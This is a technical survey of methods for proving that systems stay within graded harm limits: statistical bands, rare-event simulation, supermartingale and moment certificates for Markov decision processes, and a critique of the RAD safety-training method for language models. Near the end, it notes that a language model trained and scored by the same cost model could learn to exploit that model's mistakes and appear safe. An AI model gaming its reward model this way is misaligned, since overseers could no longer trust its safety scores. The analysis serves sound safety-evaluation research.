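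Repeated looks at the data require a correction. Each row of the table is valid if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose instead that a tester plans 30,000 runs but extends the test to 47,400 after one disaster and to 63,000 after a second. A system with a disaster probability of exactly 0.0001 would then pass 9.4% of the time, not 5%. In an appendix, Budde and colleagues solve the problem for the DKW band by checking after n, 4n, 9n and so on runs, with error allowances of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to at most δ. Another solution is to use confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the tester looks. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to models with open choices.

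### Bands that narrow in the tail

The DKW band is wasteful because its width is uniform, even though a count of zero or one in a large sample gives a much more precise estimate of a probability than a count near half the sample. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) also derives a local version whose width depends on the distribution function's value.

Berk–Jones bands take this further. At each severity they keep every probability p that is sufficiently compatible with the sample's value q, in the sense that

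k [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ] ≤ κ,

where κ is a constant chosen so that the whole band holds with the required confidence. If q = 0, the condition reduces to p being at most about κ/k. Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, estimate κ as 5.66 for 500 runs at 95% confidence. The half-width at the ends of the distribution is therefore 0.011, compared with 0.060 for the classical uniform band. Since κ grows extremely slowly with k, roughly 60,000 runs without an exceedance would be enough for a limit of 0.0001.

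| Method, with no exceedance of a limit of 0.0001 | Runs at 95% confidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One binomial test | 30,000 | One severity |
| Three binomial tests with δ split equally | 41,000 | Three severities |
| Berk–Jones band | Roughly 60,000 | Whole distribution |
| DKW band | 184 million | Whole distribution |

Dümbgen and Wellner's band is narrower in the centre. But with up to 10,000 runs, its margin at the ends was 1.5 to 2 times that of the older Berk–Jones band, which is therefore better for assessing disasters. No method can improve much on either band in the tail. Dümbgen and Wellner's argument implies that a valid 95% band for arbitrary distributions has at most about a 14% chance of putting its upper limit on the probability of the most extreme harms below 1/k.

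The advantage also appears in real data. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) used one-sided bands to bound the losses of an image-recognition system on a scale from 0 to 1. For the average loss over the worst 10% of cases, the uniform band gave an upper bound of 0.971, while the actual loss was 0.228. A Berk–Jones band gave a bound of 0.453, and a version that ignores the distribution below the tail gave 0.419, both against an actual loss of about 0.21. Even the lowest bound was about twice the actual loss. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also notes that this approach tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer direction of error for a safety test.

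### Rare-event simulation

In all these methods, disasters occur only at their natural rate. Rare-event simulation makes them more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Its two main techniques are importance sampling and importance splitting.

Importance sampling alters the model's probabilities. In the four-hour plant under "always hold", a burst occurs in about 1 run in 6,700. If the simulator raises the probability of a pressure rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and that of a burst from 0.005 to 0.5, half of all simulated runs end in a burst. The tester corrects for this by weighting each run by the ratio of its true probability to its altered one. A run in which the pressure rises in the first hour and a vessel bursts in the second has a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.005/0.5) = 0.0002. The average weight over all runs, with runs that don't burst counted as zero, estimates the true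 probability of a burst. Reaching a standard error of 1% of the true value takes about 21,000 runs with this method, compared with 67 million for plain simulation.

Importance sampling assumes that the tester knows the model's probabilities and can change them. If the new probabilities are poorly chosen, some routes to disaster can have very large weights but hardly ever be simulated, so the estimate looks precise but is far too low. In the plant, no burst can have a weight above 0.0008, so a valid confidence bound is easy to calculate. For larger models, *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) identifies the difficulty of bounding the error as the main limitation of importance sampling.

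Importance splitting keeps the probabilities unchanged and restarts runs from intermediate points on the way to an accident. Suppose an accident requires three failures in sequence, each with a probability of 0.05 once the previous one has occurred. The tester simulates 10,000 runs from the start, then 10,000 from the states in which the first failure occurred, and then 10,000 from the states in which the second occurred. In each stage, about 500 runs reach the next failure. Multiplying the three observed fractions estimates the accident probability of 0.000125 with a relative standard error of about 8%. Plain simulation with the same 30,000 runs would produce about four accidents and a relative standard error of about 50%.

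This technique requires a simulator that can save and reload its state, and a function that ranks states by how close they are to the accident. Finding a good ranking is hard, according to *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019), and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) adds that efficiency strongly depends on the levels at which runs split. For graded limits, accumulated harm seems a natural ranking, with the tiers as levels, because the stages would then estimate the whole exceedance curve. This ranking works only if disasters build up through smaller harms. In the plant, a burst takes harm from 0 to 100 in one step, so the ranking should use the pressure instead. Splitting can't help with a disaster that gives no warning, because no earlier state can be ranked as closer to it.

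### What simulation can't prove

Unlike a proof about a model, a statistical test can pass an unsafe system by luck, with probability up to δ. A developer can exploit this by testing many candidates. If 20 systems are each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes a test with δ = 5% is 64%. A regulator should therefore count every candidate tested, including abandoned ones, and divide δ by their number. Reducing δ takes relatively few extra runs. If no disasters are observed, reducing it from 5% to one in a million raises the number of runs required from 30,000 to 138,000. By contrast, making the limit on harm ten times lower requires ten times as many runs.

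Simulation can't establish that a harm is impossible. A benchmark that forbids harm above 100 requires the probability of such harm to be exactly zero, but after 30,000 runs without any, the upper bound on that probability is still 0.0001. Showing that this requirement is met takes an argument from the structure of the model.

Statistical checking leaves the largest gap when the policy is left open, because a simulator can't generate a run until something makes the agent's choices, so each test covers only one policy. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) samples policies at random, storing each as the seed of a random-number generator, and corrects the confidence bounds for the number of policies tested. A harmful policy in the sample is a counterexample, but finding none doesn't show that every policy is safe, because the sample may have missed the worst one. *Smart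 Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that how much computation the search takes depends on how common near-optimal policies are, which for a safety check means near-worst ones. Suppose an attacker causes a disaster only by picking a particular one of two actions in each of 20 situations. About one policy in a million does this, so a sample of 10,000 policies would include one only about 1% of the time.

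The problem is milder when the designer makes the choices. The designer can search for a good policy by any method, including simulation, then stop changing it and test it on new runs. Reusing the runs from the search would favour policies that did well in them by chance.

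## Proof certificates and uncertain models

To show that a system stays within its limits, a verifier only needs an upper bound on the exceedance curve that lies below them, and doesn't have to compute the curve exactly or estimate it by simulation. A certificate is a mathematical object that proves such a bound, and anyone can check it without repeating the search that found it. An untrusted AI system could do the search, because a wrong certificate would fail the check.

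### A function that does not rise on average

For limits on total harm, a certificate can take the form of a function V(s, h, t) of the current state s, the harm so far h and the number of steps left t. It must satisfy two conditions:

V(s, h, 0) ≥ f(h)

V(s, h, t) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, h + c, t − 1) for every action a.

Here c is the harm of the step, and f(h) is the quantity whose mean the verifier wants to bound. The second condition makes V a supermartingale, so its average value never rises during a run, whatever the agent does. The average at the end is therefore at most the starting value, V₀. By the first condition, it is also at least E[f(H)], so E[f(H)] ≤ V₀ under every policy. If the designer has already fixed the policy, the second condition only has to hold for the actions that policy takes.

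In the plant model, let f be 1 if a vessel has burst and 0 otherwise. Set V to 1 after a burst, and before one let

V(normal, t) = 0.00005t and V(strained, t) = 0.005 + 0.00005t.

From the normal state, the average value one hour later is 0.99 × 0.00005(t − 1) + 0.01 × [0.005 + 0.00005(t − 1)], which equals 0.00005t. From the strained state, the average falls whether the agent vents or holds. The probability of a burst in T hours is therefore at most 0.00005T under any policy.

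These two formulas cover every length of run, whereas an exact method must extend its calculation hour by hour. However, the bound they give is somewhat loose. For a four-hour run it is 0.0002, but the highest probability that any policy can cause is 0.00015, because the formulas include a pressure rise in the last hour, which comes too late to burst a vessel.

### End conditions for each form of limit

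The choice of f determines which limit the certificate proves.

| Form | Final value f(h) | Test on the starting value V₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold s with limit p | 1 if h ≥ s, otherwise 0 | V₀ ≤ p |
| Limit line C/x^a | h^a | V₀ ≤ C |
| CVaR cap c at tail share α | (h − η)+ for one chosen η | η + V₀/α ≤ c |
| Second-order dominance | (h − η)+ for each benchmark severity η | V₀ ≤ E[(Y − η)+] |

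The first row works because the mean of an indicator is the probability of its event. The CVaR row comes from substituting the bound on expected excess into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which gives a valid upper bound for any η. For system A, the expected excess over η = 1 is 0.0144. At a tail share of 0.1%, a certificate can start as high as 0.018, a quarter above the true value, and still prove the CVaR cap of 19. Second-order dominance needs one certificate for each benchmark severity, so the running example needs four.

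The row for limit lines uses the moment bound from exact checking, which also holds for fractional powers: P(H ≥ x) ≤ E[H^a]/x^a ≤ V₀/x^a for every severity x. A single certificate therefore covers the whole line, with no gaps between thresholds and no need for a maximum harm. However, the method rejects many systems that meet the line. System A meets the line 0.01/x at severities 1, 10 and 100, but its mean is 0.0224, so the best certificate with a = 1 proves only that it meets the line 0.0224/x. A system with the same pattern of harm would have to use less than 36% of the allowance at each severity to pass. The method works much better for systems with one dominant kind of accident, because their curves approach the line at only one point.

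### What system A's moments prove

A power of H can also serve as a certificate for a single tier. The second moment of system A is

E[H²] = 1 × 0.0072 + 100 × 0.00072 + 10,000 × 0.00008 = 0.8792.

Dividing by 100² gives P(H ≥ 100) ≤ 0.000088, which is below the disaster limit of 0.0001. Dividing by 10² gives only P(H ≥ 10) ≤ 0.0088, almost nine times the limit on serious accidents.

| Quantity with a known mean | Bound on P(H ≥ 10) | Bound on P(H ≥ 100) |
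|---|---|---|
| H | 0.00224 | 0.000224 |
| H² | 0.00879 | 0.0000879 |
| H³ | 0.0807 | 0.0000807 |
| Square of the smaller of H and 10 | 0.000872 | 0.000872 |
| True probability | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |
| Limit | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Squaring makes each disaster count as 10,000, so disasters contribute 0.8 of the 0.8792 and far outweigh the serious accidents. Lower powers give too much weight to minor injuries. No power of H, whole or fractional, brings the bound at severity 10 below 0.0022. Counting every harm above 10 as 10 before squaring solves the problem, as the fourth row shows.

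That repair has a cost, because a capped power needs a harm counter up to the cap and an ordinary power doesn't. If R is the harm still to come, then

E[(h + R)²] = h² + 2h E[R] + E[R²],

so a certificate for the second moment has to store just two numbers for each state, an upper bound on the mean of R and one on its second moment. Moments therefore suit the top tier, where a counter would be longest, and indicators suit the lower tiers.

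### Moment bounds for programs

For a small Markov chain, a verifier can get the moments by solving linear equations. A program with real-valued variables has infinitely many states, so someone instead has to find formulas that satisfy the inequalities. Kura, Urabe and Hasuo automate this search for running times in *Tail Probabilities for Randomized Program Runtimes via Martingales for Higher Moments* (2018). If m₁ and m₂ bound the first two moments of the remaining time after a step, then m₁ + 1 and m₂ + 2m₁ + 1 bound them before it. For a step that causes harm c, the bounds would become m₁ + c and m₂ + 2c m₁ + c².

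The tool starts from a template, such as a linear formula with unknown coefficients for each line of the program, and a standard optimiser finds coefficients that satisfy the conditions. One test program collects coupons until it has all four types. The first moment gives an upper bound of 0.680 on the probability that it runs for 100 steps or more, and the fifth moment lowers this bound to 0.105. The method can also handle runs that are far too long to simulate. For a random walk that starts 200 million units from its goal, the tool took less than 0.02 seconds to show that the probability of the walk lasting 10¹¹ steps or more is at most about 0.05.

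If a program leaves choices open, the bounds hold for the worst policy, but they can be loose. In one of Kura and colleagues' examples, the method gives 6 and 37.5 for the first two moments, although the true worst values are 6 and 36. It picks the worst choice separately for each moment, and no single policy makes all those choices. The search can also miss certificates that exist. For one random walk, the optimiser reported no solution for the third moment, even though a person can verify one by hand.

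Wang, Hoffmann and Reps (2020), in *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs*, extend the approach from running time to any accumulated cost, and from raw moments to the variance. They then use Cantelli's inequality, by which the probability of exceeding the mean by at least a is at most Var/(Var + a²). For a random walk that must travel a distance d, they bound the probability of taking at least 4d steps. As d grows, the bound from the mean approaches 1/2, the bound from the second moment approaches 1/4, and the bound from the variance approaches zero. Their tool took less than 10 seconds on each benchmark program it shared with Kura and colleagues' tool, and it found third and fourth moments for random walks on which that tool had failed.

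The variance helps when harm builds up from many small events. If a plant's yearly emissions have a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, the second moment bounds the probability of reaching 200 by 0.25, while Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance, bounds it by 0.01. The variance adds almost nothing for rare accidents. System A's mean is so close to zero that its variance nearly equals its second moment, so the bound at severity 10 improves only from 0.00879 to 0.00875.

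An upper bound on the variance also requires a lower bound on the mean, because Var(H) = E[H²] − E[H]². Lower bounds need more care than upper bounds, because a function can satisfy the step condition at every step while predicting future harm that never occurs. Wang and colleagues exclude this by requiring the running time to have enough finite moments and the bounding formulas to grow at most polynomially in the number of steps. Both requirements hold automatically if every run has a fixed length and the harm of each step is bounded.

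### Machine-checked certificates for MDPs

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, built a checker and verified it with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. For an upper limit on the probability of reaching a set of bad states, the certificate is a list with one number x(s) for each state. The numbers must equal 1 in bad states, and everywhere else they must satisfy

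x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) for every action a.

This is the indicator certificate without a time variable. It proves a limit on P(H ≥ 10) for every policy on the unfolded model, where the bad states are those with harm of at least 10.

Second-order dominance and CVaR need expected costs, and a certificate for these gives each state a second number. These numbers prove that no run can reach a state that has a finite bound and from which some policy could keep the run from ever ending. This proof is necessary because the usual convention assigns infinite cost to a run that doesn't end. A verifier can then bound E[(H − η)+] by assigning each run a cost at its last step equal to its excess over η.

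Chatterjee and colleagues also certify lower bounds, which a regulator could use to prove that a system breaks a limit. The certificate must satisfy the reversed inequality and also show that every state with a positive bound has a route to the bad states. Without the second requirement, a harmless state that leads only back to itself would pass with x = 1, although a run that enters it never reaches a bad state.

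A version of Storm extended to produce certificates solved and certified 396 of 447 standard benchmark instances with at least one of its two main methods. Storm's ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because floating-point rounding broke the inequalities they must satisfy, often by a tiny amount. Rounding every result in the safe direction and damping each update made most of them valid. Producing a certificate typically took up to four times as long as the calculation alone. The verified checker, which uses exact fractions, usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states. For models with more than 10 million states, Storm usually ran out of time before it produced a certificate.

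The machine-checked proof shows that if the checker's algorithm accepts a certificate, the certificate gives a true bound for the MDP the algorithm was given. The proof doesn't cover the software that builds the MDP from a description in PRISM's language, the software that writes and reads the files, or mistakes in the description itself.

### Certificates for a set of possible models

So far the transition probabilities have been exact. If the verifier knows only that they lie in some set, the step condition must hold for every distribution in the set. Suppose the probability of a burst when the agent holds the pressure could be anything up to 0.006. Replacing 0.005 by 0.006 and 0.00005 by 0.00006 in the plant's two formulas gives a certificate that is valid for all these models, with a bound of 0.00006T. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) concerns a related case where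 the transition probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters.

In practice the set usually comes from data. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, show how to build it and how to certify limits of the form

P( Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) > d ) ≤ δ,

where c is the harm of a step on a scale from 0 to 1. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later harm counts for less. A threshold list becomes several such limits with the same c and different values of d and δ.

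The method starts with a harm budget of d and subtracts the harm of each step. A table gives the probability q(s, b, t) that the budget ends below zero, given state s, remaining budget b and time t. At the final time, the entry is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. Each earlier entry is the average of the entries that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities.

Runs never end, so the method stops counting harm at a time after which the remaining discounted harm can't exceed a small allowance, and it subtracts that allowance from the budget at the start. It then rounds the budget down, and each step's harm up, to a multiple of a grid width. Every run that exceeds the original budget therefore also fails the rounded test.

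With γ = 0.99, the settings in Lu and Yi's main theorem require a grid width of at most 0.000078 and at least 1,407 steps. A budget of 1 then has about 12,800 levels, so the table has 18 million entries for each state of the model. If runs have a fixed length and harm takes whole-number values, this rounding is unnecessary, and the table is the unfolded model with the counter running backwards.

**The worst case over a confidence set.** The method draws n samples of the next state for each pair of a state and an action. It then considers every distribution p whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies, a standard measure of how badly p explains the data, is at most

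κ = [ (m − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(N/ζ) ] / n.

Here m is the largest number of states that can follow any pair, N is the number of pairs, and ζ is the probability that the sets fail to contain the true model. Each entry of the table uses the p in the set that gives the highest average.

Suppose a million samples of each of the plant's four pairs show a pressure rise in 1% of normal hours and a burst in 0.5% of holds. With ζ = 5%, the sets allow probabilities of up to 0.0106 and 0.0054. This raises the bound on the probability of a disaster under "always hold" from 0.00015 to 0.00017. Even if the samples had contained no bursts, the set would have allowed a burst probability of up to 0.000018.

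The sets hold for all pairs at once, so the certificate is valid for every policy the table can represent, including one a developer picks after looking at the data. Unlike a test on simulated runs, it needs no correction for the number of policies tried, because the samples describe the model rather than a particular policy.

When several limits apply at once, each in general has its own budget, and the table must list every combination of budgets. Budgets of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 would give about 2 billion combinations. For tiers of a single harm, however, one budget is enough, because every step reduces all three budgets by the same amount and the differences between them stay fixed. This doesn't hold for separate kinds of harm. The error rate ζ covers all the limits together, so the tester doesn't have to divide it among them.

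### How many samples the method needs

The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificates meet slightly tightened limits. It returns "unresolved" if it finds none. Lu and Yi prove that, for a fixed m, the total number of samples it needs is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

N × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

In this formula, ρ is a safety margin, and ε is the acceptable loss of reward compared with the best policy whose violation probability, after rounding, is at least ρ below each limit. They also prove that, in general, no algorithm can improve on this formula by more than logarithmic factors.

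Because of the margin, the guarantee requires many samples when harms are rare. If the limit is 0.0001 and the best policy has a disaster probability of 0.00008, as system A does, then ρ can be at most 0.00002. With γ = 0.99, the second term alone is 250 billion samples for each pair. The true requirement may be much lower, because the proof of the lower bound uses models with violation probabilities of roughly 0.22, and estimating a small probability to within a given margin takes fewer samples than estimating a moderate one. The confidence sets already reflect this difference, as the narrow range for unobserved bursts shows, but the theorem's sample requirement does not account for it.

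The theorem also assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that finds a nearly best certified policy whenever one exists. Lu and Yi prove that exact planning is NP-hard even when the model is known and deterministic. In their proof, the agent decides whether to take each item in a series, with the item's value as reward and its weight as harm. Maximising reward within the harm budget is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A regulator who receives a finished policy doesn't need the oracle, since certifying one policy only requires filling in its table.

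A second algorithm in the paper improves a policy by trial and error, without estimating a model, and then tests the result on new runs. The test uses a margin that doesn't depend on the size of the limit. With ρ = 0.00002 and a confidence level of 95%, it would take about 18 billion runs for one limit, whereas a binomial test with 2 million runs would pass system A 90% of the time. For rare harms, the algorithm needs a different final test.

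### The battery experiment

Lu and Yi tested the model-based method on a simulated electricity network with 14 nodes and one battery. The agent charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle, and harm is the overloading of transmission lines. The probability that total discounted harm exceeds 0.3 must be at most 0.15.

The experiment compared this method, which uses an indicator certificate, with one that uses a first-moment certificate. The first-moment method requires expected harm to be at most 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, which implies the same limit by Markov's inequality. With 1,500 samples per pair, the indicator method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in all 60. The first-moment method returned nothing with 10,000 samples or fewer, and it excluded the best policy even with the true model.

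The rewards were nearly equal, at 4.464 and 4.455, so the main benefit in this example was the smaller number of samples. The test also provides little evidence about disasters, because its limit of 0.15 is 1,500 times the disaster limit in the running example.

### CVaR as protection against model error

A CVaR cap already provides some protection against errors in the model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, imagine an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors of their choice. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any run must be at most K. Chow and colleagues prove that

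CVaR of H at tail share 1/K = highest mean harm the adversary can cause.

The product of the factors is the ratio between a run's new probability and its old one. The adversary does the most damage by making the worst runs K times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1. Those runs originally had a total probability of 1/K, and their average harm is the CVaR. The adversary can do this step by step if the factors may depend on the harm so far.

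For system A with K = 1,000, the probability of a disaster rises to 0.08 and that of a serious accident to 0.72, and minor injuries make up the remaining 0.2. The mean harm is then 8 + 7.2 + 0.2 = 15.4, which is system A's CVaR at 0.1%. A regulator who caps this CVaR at 19 therefore caps the mean harm at 19 under every model within the adversary's budget.

The budget applies to the whole run, so the adversary can't use all of it at every step. In the earlier example of nested CVaR, a plant becomes strained with probability 0.1 and then bursts with probability 0.1, causing harm of 100. With K = 10, the adversary can make either the strain or the burst certain, but not both, so the mean harm is at most 10. If the adversary had a new factor of 10 at each step, it could make both certain, and the mean harm would reach the nested value of 100.

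Under the same budget, no run becomes more than K times as likely, so no exceedance probability grows by more than a factor of K. System A uses 80% of its allowance at each severity, so it still meets its limit line if K is at most 1.25.

A budget of 1,000 gives less protection than it seems to, because small errors multiply over a long run. If each of 1,000 steps is 1% more likely than the model states, the whole run is about 21,000 times as likely. The theorem also covers only accidents whose probability the model understates, not those it gives a probability of zero, because the adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities.

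### Harms outside the model

No certificate covers a harm that the model leaves out. If the vented gas is toxic and the plant model has no state for poisoned neighbours, every bound on H is still mathematically correct, but none accounts for the poisoning. Confidence sets don't solve this. Lu and Yi's sets allow for transitions that never occurred in the samples, but only to states already in the model.

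A wrong severity scale causes a different failure. Lu and Yi assume that the harm of each step is known exactly, and the certificates in the other papers also take it as given. Suppose that venting causes harm of 1.2 instead of 1. Nine ventings then add up to 10.8, so a run that the model places below the threshold for serious accidents is actually above it. Moment certificates are especially sensitive to errors at the top of the scale. If a disaster in system A should count as 1,000, the second moment rises from 0.88 to 80. The change does not affect an indicator certificate at severity 100, because those runs were already above the threshold.

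A modeller can at least make the first gap explicit by adding an "unknown disaster" state that the system may enter at any step with a small assumed probability. Certificates then include this probability like any other. At one in a million per step, a run of 100 steps uses up the entire disaster allowance of 0.0001, leaving none for the modelled accidents. The assumed probability has to come from experience with similar systems or from expert judgement, because nothing in the model can justify it.

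## Stochastic dominance as a training constraint for language models

Model checking and certificates need a world model with explicit probabilities. Nobody has one for a large language model's conversations, so developers limit harmful output mainly through training and testing. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) introduce Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which uses first-order dominance as a training constraint, with another language model's costs as the benchmark.

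RAD builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a scoring model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. An earlier variant, Safe RLHF, uses two scoring models: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It maximises average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, while keeping average cost at or below a limit τ. RAD keeps this objective but replaces the limit on average cost.

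### The quantile-gap measure

Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a model's responses do not exceed. RAD compares the reference model with the new model at every q and requires

∫₀¹ ( Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q) )+ dq ≥ κ.

The left side is the quantile-gap measure, which adds up the gaps wherever the new model has a lower cost than the reference and counts all other gaps as zero. First-order dominance would require the new model's cost to be no higher than the reference's at any q. RAD's constraint only requires the favourable gaps to total at least κ, however large the unfavourable gaps are.

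Suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 1, while the new model's responses have a cost of 0 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01. The measure is 0.99, so the new model passes for any κ up to 0.99, although its worst responses have 100 times the reference's cost. The unfavourable gaps also total 0.99 (0.01 × 99), so the average cost is still 1.

The running example shows the same problem with the benchmark Y in place of the reference model.

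| | Favourable gaps | Unfavourable gaps | Reduction in mean harm | First-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.0056 | pass |
| System B | 0.0172 | 0.0072 | 0.0100 | fail |
| System C | 0.0170 | 0.0090 | 0.0080 | fail |

With κ = 0.01, RAD's constraint admits B and C and rejects A, the only system that dominates the benchmark.

The constraint is even weaker than the limit it replaces. The reduction in mean cost equals the favourable gaps minus the unfavourable gaps, so any model that lowers the mean cost by κ has favourable gaps of at least κ. In the experiments, the reference model's mean cost was about 0, κ was 10 and Safe RLHF's limit τ was −10, so every model that met Safe RLHF's limit would also have met RAD's unweighted constraint.

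Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of a reduction of κ holds only if the unfavourable gaps vanish, which they say typically happens as training converges. They report only the difference between the two totals, so readers can't check whether the gaps vanish.

A direct fix is to limit the unfavourable gaps instead. Requiring them to total zero is the same as requiring first-order dominance. In practice, training could only bring the total below some tolerance, which would have to be very small for rare harms. For example, System C doubles the probability of a disaster, yet its unfavourable gaps total only 0.009.

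### Quantile weights and spectral risk measures

A developer who cares most about the worst responses can multiply each gap by a weight w(q) before adding them up. These weights connect RAD to spectral risk measures, which have the form

ρ(H) = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q(q) dq,

where w is never negative, never decreases as q rises, and has a total of 1. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 1/α on the worst share α, and zero elsewhere, gives CVaR. Between these extremes lie smooth curves such as w(q) = 2q, which gives more weight to worse outcomes without ignoring the rest. Value-at-risk puts all its weight on one quantile, so it isn't a spectral measure, but RAD can use it too.

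The weighted favourable gaps minus the weighted unfavourable gaps equal the reduction in ρ. Chittepu and colleagues describe this as universal control over spectral risk measures, but it depends on the same missing condition. In the example with the constant reference, the weighted favourable gaps for CVaR over the worst 10% of responses are 0.9. The new model therefore passes with κ = 0.9, although its CVaR is 10 and the reference's is 1. The test would detect the problem only with a tail share of 1% or less, because the new model is then worse across the whole tail.

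Actual dominance, even if only second-order, controls every spectral measure. Each spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail shares, and second-order dominance caps each of these CVaRs at the benchmark's value. System B is therefore no worse than the benchmark on any spectral measure.

### Training with optimal transport

To train a model, the algorithm has to know how the measure changes when the costs change slightly. Chittepu and colleagues rewrite the measure as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

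quantile-gap measure = min E[ (C_ref − C_new)+ ],

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the new model's costs with the reference's. Suppose the new model's responses cost 0 and 6 and the reference's cost 1 and 4. Pairing them in order gives gaps of 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. The other pairing gives gaps of 4 and 0, with an average of 2, so the measure is 0.5.

The best pairing can change abruptly when a cost moves slightly, so the algorithm smooths the result by adding a small bonus for spreading each cost over several partners. It finds the pairing by Sinkhorn iteration, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both have the correct sums. At the strength used in the experiments, this smoothing lowers the measure by less than 0.1 with 100 quantiles, which is negligible compared with κ = 10.

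In each training step, the current model writes two responses to every prompt in a batch. The cost model scores them, and the sorted scores provide the quantiles. Each response gets a bonus added to its reward. Ignoring smoothing, the unweighted bonus is proportional to the number of quantile levels where the current model already beats the reference and the response's cost score is no higher than the current model's quantile. A multiplier increases the bonus while the measure is below κ and reduces it once above.

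This bonus does little to make the worst responses less severe. In the example with the constant reference, a response with a harm score of 100 and one with a score of 2 both earn no bonus, so the bonus doesn't reward turning the first into the second. The gradient is also approximate. The exact derivative of a quantile divides by the probability density at that quantile, which is unknown, so Chittepu and colleagues leave out the density. Density is usually low in the tail, so the omission understates how strongly the tail quantiles respond to training.

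### Results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on examples of instructions and answers to get the reference model. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. They then trained seven RAD variants with different weights, using three random seeds for each.

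On the BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model classified 55% of the reference model's responses as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's. The second test was on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses to these prompts and chose the less harmful one.

| RAD weights | Safe responses on BeaverTails | Risk reduction compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
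|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (mean) | 92% ± 5 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| Value-at-risk | 88% ± 10 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% ± 0 | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% ± 0 | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% |
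| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |

The third column uses each variant's own risk measure. The scales differ between rows, so only the signs and the spreads are comparable.

Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently give a higher proportion of safe responses than the baselines, but the uniform and value-at-risk variants gave a lower proportion than Safe RLHF. The evidence is strongest for the CVaR variant, which gave the most safe responses and clearly reduced the average cost of the worst 10%, though its average cost over all responses was higher than Safe RLHF's. The CVaR, value-at-risk and linear variants were less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, while the other four were about as helpful.

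The HarmBench results are less clear. All seven variants beat the reference model, with win rates between 67% and 77%, but Safe RLHF also beat it, with a win rate of 68%. Five variants won more often than they lost against Safe RLHF, but the lead was much larger than the variation between seeds only for the power weights.

The dominance constraint also may not have caused the gains. Safe RLHF trained a separate critic network to estimate future scores, while RAD used a simpler algorithm without one. A fairer comparison would combine RAD's algorithm with Safe RLHF's average-cost limit. On BeaverTails, the same cost model was used to train the language models and to score their responses, so a language model that had learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes would look safe.

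None of these results concerns very rare harm. The CVaR variant covers the worst 10% of responses, while the running example concerns the worst 0.1%. CVaR gives the worst 1 in 1,000 responses only 1% of the total weight, and the power and exponential weights give them less, about 0.3%.

### A relative benchmark and a learned cost

RAD's benchmark is another model, so passing doesn't put an absolute limit on harm. Nearly half of the reference model's responses were unsafe, so it is easy to improve on. RAD uses only the reference model's cost quantiles, so a developer could replace them with those of a benchmark that society accepts. That would require a cost scale that has meaning outside the training run.

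The learned cost doesn't have such a scale. The cost model learns from comparisons, and only differences between its scores affect its predictions. When two scores differ by 10, the model predicts odds of about 22,000 to 1 that a person would call the higher-scoring response more harmful, but the difference doesn't measure how much more harm that response would do. Changing the costs while preserving their order can change the size of a quantile gap but not a first-order verdict.

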